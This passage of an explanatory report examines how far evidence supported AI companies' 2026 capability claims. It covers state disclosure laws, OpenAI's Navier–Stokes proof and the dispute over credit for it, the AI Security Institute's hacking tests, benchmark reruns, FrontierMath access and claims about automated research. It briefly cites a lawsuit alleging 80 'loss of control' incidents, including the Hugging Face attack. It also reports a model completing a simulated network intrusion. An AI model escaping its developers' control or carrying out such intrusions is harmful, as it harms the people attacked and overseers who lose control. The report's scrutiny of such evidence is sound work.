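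California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication instead of inspection. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a report can state that none were involved. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

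SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This description resembles a redaction summary statement, but the developer writes it instead of an inspector. The duty to keep the full version helps make the description enforceable, because the state's attorney general can sue over a materially false or misleading statement, and a court could then compare the two versions.

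The law also protects employees who assess safety risks if they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It does not list outside evaluators, so an engineer who talks to an embedded evaluator has to rely on the evaluator's contract for protection.

Two other California bills dealt with the inspectors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Developers would still have chosen their certifier, from a list that the state controlled. AB 1405, in the version that the state Assembly passed in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints. Such a register could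 expose auditors' conflicts of interest, but it would not give them access to a company that refused to admit them.

New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach in many respects. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

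The one-page White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but, according to Reuters, does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews. Companies can therefore choose their own evaluators and negotiate what to show them and what to publish, as OpenAI did with its four evaluators.

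A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose more than any of these arrangements can, but only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers will be able to demand internal messages and question employees under oath without needing OpenAI to approve which ones.

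## What the evidence supported in four kinds of AI capability claim

Few of the claims that AI companies made in 2026 reached a court or an embedded evaluator, so most readers had to judge them from what the companies and a few outsiders published. For each claim about mathematics, hacking, benchmark scores or automated research, readers can ask whether the evidence is authentic, whether it is complete, and whether it supports the claim. The answers sometimes differed even between two claims in the same announcement.

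### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute, the American foundation that offers the $1 million prize, asks whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. Its official problem statement allows four answers, labelled A to D. A and B are that smooth flows last forever, while C and D are that a flow can break down. A proof of C or D may include an outside force on the fluid, such as stirring.

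OpenAI claimed C and D. In the example OpenAI describes, the fluid begins at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, stretches and shrinks, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

Once OpenAI had released the paper and the Lean code, nobody needed to worry about forgery or discarded attempts, but mathematicians still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the institute's problem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. Mathematicians had learned little from the 166-page paper, which several called virtually unreadable.

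Official bodies were more cautious. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (10 September 2026) said the problem "may finally have been resolved". A day later the Clay institute said it had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, said OpenAI's proof had not yet been verified as confidently as a newer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

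Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released that newer proof in November as 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library examined the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis, and certified both as correct. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain of the result, though Alpöge had not released the written version and admitted that he did not fully understand the argument.

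OpenAI's theorem was also narrower than many headlines suggested. Scientific American called the outside force an often-ignored piece of the prize problem, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published material narrowed the claim. OpenAI appears to have solved the problem as the institute wrote it, but did not show that a fluid can break down without an outside force.

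On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed in a 79-page paper to have shown exactly that. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release, so nobody else could finish checking the paper. Mathematical evidence can also be incomplete if part of a proof is a calculation that only its authors have.

Discarded attempts matter again when a company offers proofs as evidence of how good its models are. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The manuscripts alone would have shown only that the model sometimes succeeds, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that the company had given it about 4,000 problems. If each group of results answered one problem, the model produced results for about one in eleven.

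### How much people helped the agents

The Navier–Stokes proof cannot show who thought of it. OpenAI's announcement does give an account of how the staff directed the work:

1. On 1 September they heard rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others.
2. They suggested answers A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others.
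3. They also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved a version of the Euler problem, which asks the same question about a fluid without viscosity.
4. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with other groups, including the one that found the proof.

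That group had about 10,000 agents, and they finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. NPR estimated that the computing would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

Quanta Magazine described the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which fits this account, in which people chose the problem, moved the agents around and decided when to combine their ideas. The account doesn't show how much mathematics the prompts contained. "Try a smooth force" and "try this particular vortex" would both count as follow-up prompts, but a person who wrote the second would deserve much more of the credit.

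Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had simply given its model the problem statement, and that he learned about the team, the easier problems and the use of Codex only as the conversation went on. If he is right, OpenAI's first account left out most of the human involvement.

An inspector could settle much of this by reading the prompts. Reading the agents' messages would take longer, because they sent 2.7 million while working on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds each, that is 7,500 hours.

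### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked privately on related problems for most of a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had put their drafts into Codex. In mid-August they solved the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. They published the solution on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then adopted their method.

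OpenAI says a rumour prompted its effort and that it later realised the rumour was about the pair. It also agrees that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. The two sides still disagree about whether anything more than a rumour reached OpenAI.

Buckmaster's main evidence is the choice of approach. He says almost nobody else he knew of was trying to win the prize with a smooth force, and that a model would not arrive at this approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. He also says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. He told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI, or its agents, had known more than it admitted. In his first statement, however, he said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

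OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, told reporters that its model had solved the Euler problem without an outside force and by totally different means. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof, however, follows a method similar to the pair's. But two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed that method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

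The similarity is therefore weak evidence of copying. If copying would lead to a similar method nine times in ten, and independent work from the same published papers would do so half the time, the similarity multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.8. The rumour may have helped OpenAI even if it saw no private draft, because a company that thinks a problem has just been solved has good reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

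OpenAI's position on training has changed. In September it said it could not rule out an influence from de-identified data. Hindustan Times reports that an internal investigation later confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". The later statement may well be right, since a company can search its training data or check which users' data it excluded. But it is an attestation in the company's own favour, unlike the September admission. As quoted, it also doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts.

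To check the process claims, an inspector would need:

- every prompt the staff sent, with its time, to see when the outside force came in and whose idea it was
- the staff's messages from 1 September, to see what the rumour contained
- the access logs for Buckmaster's and Alpöge's accounts
- the list of training data for each version of the model, and the rules for using customers' conversations.

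OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. They would have been motivated inspectors, well qualified to recognise their own ideas. But the prompts would not have settled the question about training, and no written record would reveal a tip passed on in conversation.

Credit is also in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put his name on a paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work but apologises for one remark. This dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) pointed out that other researchers have to decide whether they can safely use the same tools for unpublished work, so the question about private drafts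 affects many more people than the dispute over credit.

### Anthropic's hacking claims and the British tests

The hashes that Anthropic published in April 2026 could not show that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model's hacking ability, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

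The institute counted the attempts itself, so its result is much stronger evidence than recordings of three successes would have been. A model that succeeds 30% of the time is more than 2,000 times as likely to succeed in exactly three of ten attempts as a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

Direct testing also removes most doubts about authenticity, because the institute built the test, gave the instructions and kept the results. The institute can also change the network and rerun the test, which nobody can do with a transcript. It still relies on the developer to connect it to the model named in the claim.

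Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get six or more of those about 18% of the time. The tests show that both versions can complete the attack, but they are only modest evidence that the later one is better. They would have been even weaker evidence of safety, because if the model had failed all ten times, the institute could have been 95% confident only that its success rate under those conditions was below about 26%.

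The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network. It also isn't a direct test of Anthropic's main claim, because attacking a practice network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in a web browser. The outside reviews of individual flaws are better evidence for that claim.

### Repeating a benchmark

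If a test is public and customers can use the model, an outsider can rerun the test. Epoch AI, a research group, reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
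| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed.

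The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations but not against small ones. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Six of the seven companies that reported their own scores gave higher figures than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. At least six of seven would be higher by chance about 6% of the time. Even if the gap is real, it could have an innocent cause, such as a company knowing the best settings for its own model.

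Epoch tested only one model per developer, on one benchmark. Its method also can't detect whether a model saw the questions during training, because such a model would score just as well when Epoch repeated the test.

### FrontierMath and access to the questions

Test-makers keep questions secret so that models can't be trained on them, but this works only if the developer can't see them either. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created. Earlier models had scored around 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

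Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch would hold back the solutions to a set of 50 problems. The audience had no way to check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. The held-back set was a better safeguard, because if a model did as well on those problems as on the rest, training on the solutions could not explain its score.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's December score did not prove that OpenAI had misused the problems, because the public model differed from the one tested in December. OpenAI may also have given the earlier model more computing power or better software. The December score was still a poor guide to what customers would get.

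### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software that connects a model to a test can affect the score as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, meaning the text it has available as it works. A long game produces a lot of text, and the model can lose a rule it discovered earlier if the software doesn't keep the relevant part.

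Both scores are authentic, but they support different claims. If a competitor's model scored 70% with the standard software, Astra's 99.9% would not show that Astra was the better model. That comparison should use Astra's 62.7%, as ARC Prize does. But 62.7% was far below the limit of Astra's ability. A company reporting that its model lacks a dangerous ability should therefore test it with the best software it can find, even if this makes the score harder to compare with others.

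OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test is true only of the second set-up, and neither score shows how well Astra does on tasks unlike these games.

### Claims about automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure was for August, up from below 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

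The percentage depends on how Anthropic counts the work. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 eight-hour tasks, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks, but those tasks would account for only about 4% of the hours.

It also depends on the rater's accuracy. If Claude really led 10% of the work, a rater that recognised 90% of those cases but wrongly credited Claude with a fifth of the rest would report 27%. The February figure is some evidence against an error of this size, because the same rater would have reported about 20% then even if Claude had led nothing. This comparison fails if Anthropic changed the rating model or its instructions between the two measurements. The rater could also have become less accurate as Claude took part in more of the work and the cases became harder to classify.

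An inspector would need several kinds of records to check the figure:

- a full list of the month's research work, which she could compare with code changes and the logs of computing jobs
- the definition of "leads" and the instructions for the rating models, for both February and August
- the underlying conversations and results, including work by Claude that people later corrected or threw away.

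She could then draw 200 items at random and have people rate them without seeing Anthropic's ratings, which would estimate the share to within about six percentage points. Using another company's model as a second rater would help show whether Claude's ratings favour Claude.

OpenAI's claim is about a level of ability. On 6 September it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The strength of this claim depends heavily on how much direction the system needs. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. An intervention might be a routine approval or the rescue of a project that was about to fail.

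An inspector judging this claim would need to see every task OpenAI tried, including the failures, and a log of what people did during each task. She would also need to know who estimated how long a researcher would take, and whether they did so before seeing the system's results. Showing that the system matches an intern requires comparing it with real researchers on the same tasks.

The closest thing to an outside check since then is METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. But speedup is different from the share of work that Claude leads. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without speeding them up much if people spent as long checking its work as they used to spend doing the work themselves.

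OpenAI's intern claim has had less outside scrutiny. The published terms for the four evaluators OpenAI admitted in November don't include checking whether its system can do a researcher's job.

### The evidence claim by claim

| Claim | Who saw what | What the evidence established | What it did not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes | Everyone could read the paper and run the Lean code | Very probably, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force | That a flow can break down without a force |
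| It did so without the pair's private work | The public saw OpenAI's account; OpenAI investigated itself | A rumour prompted the effort, and staff steered the agents | Whether private information reached the staff or the training data |
| Mythos Preview is highly capable at hacking | The AI Security Institute ran its own tests | It can complete a long attack on an undefended practice network | Its exact success rate, or its success against active defenders |
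| Developers report GPQA scores accurately | Epoch reran the test on eight models | No sign of large exaggeration | That scores are free of small exaggerations or training on the questions |
| o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath | OpenAI ran the test and had most of the solutions | That the public version scored about 10% when Epoch tested it | Why the two scores differed |
| GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize reported scores with two kinds of software | 99.9% with OpenAI's features, 62.7% without them | That it leads other models by the margin the higher score suggests |
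| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic's own models rated the work | That Anthropic's method gave a much higher figure in August than in February | Whether the ratings are right, or how much they say about speed |
| OpenAI has an "automated research intern" | OpenAI measured its own system | That OpenAI considers its own definition met | How often the system fails, or how much help it needs |
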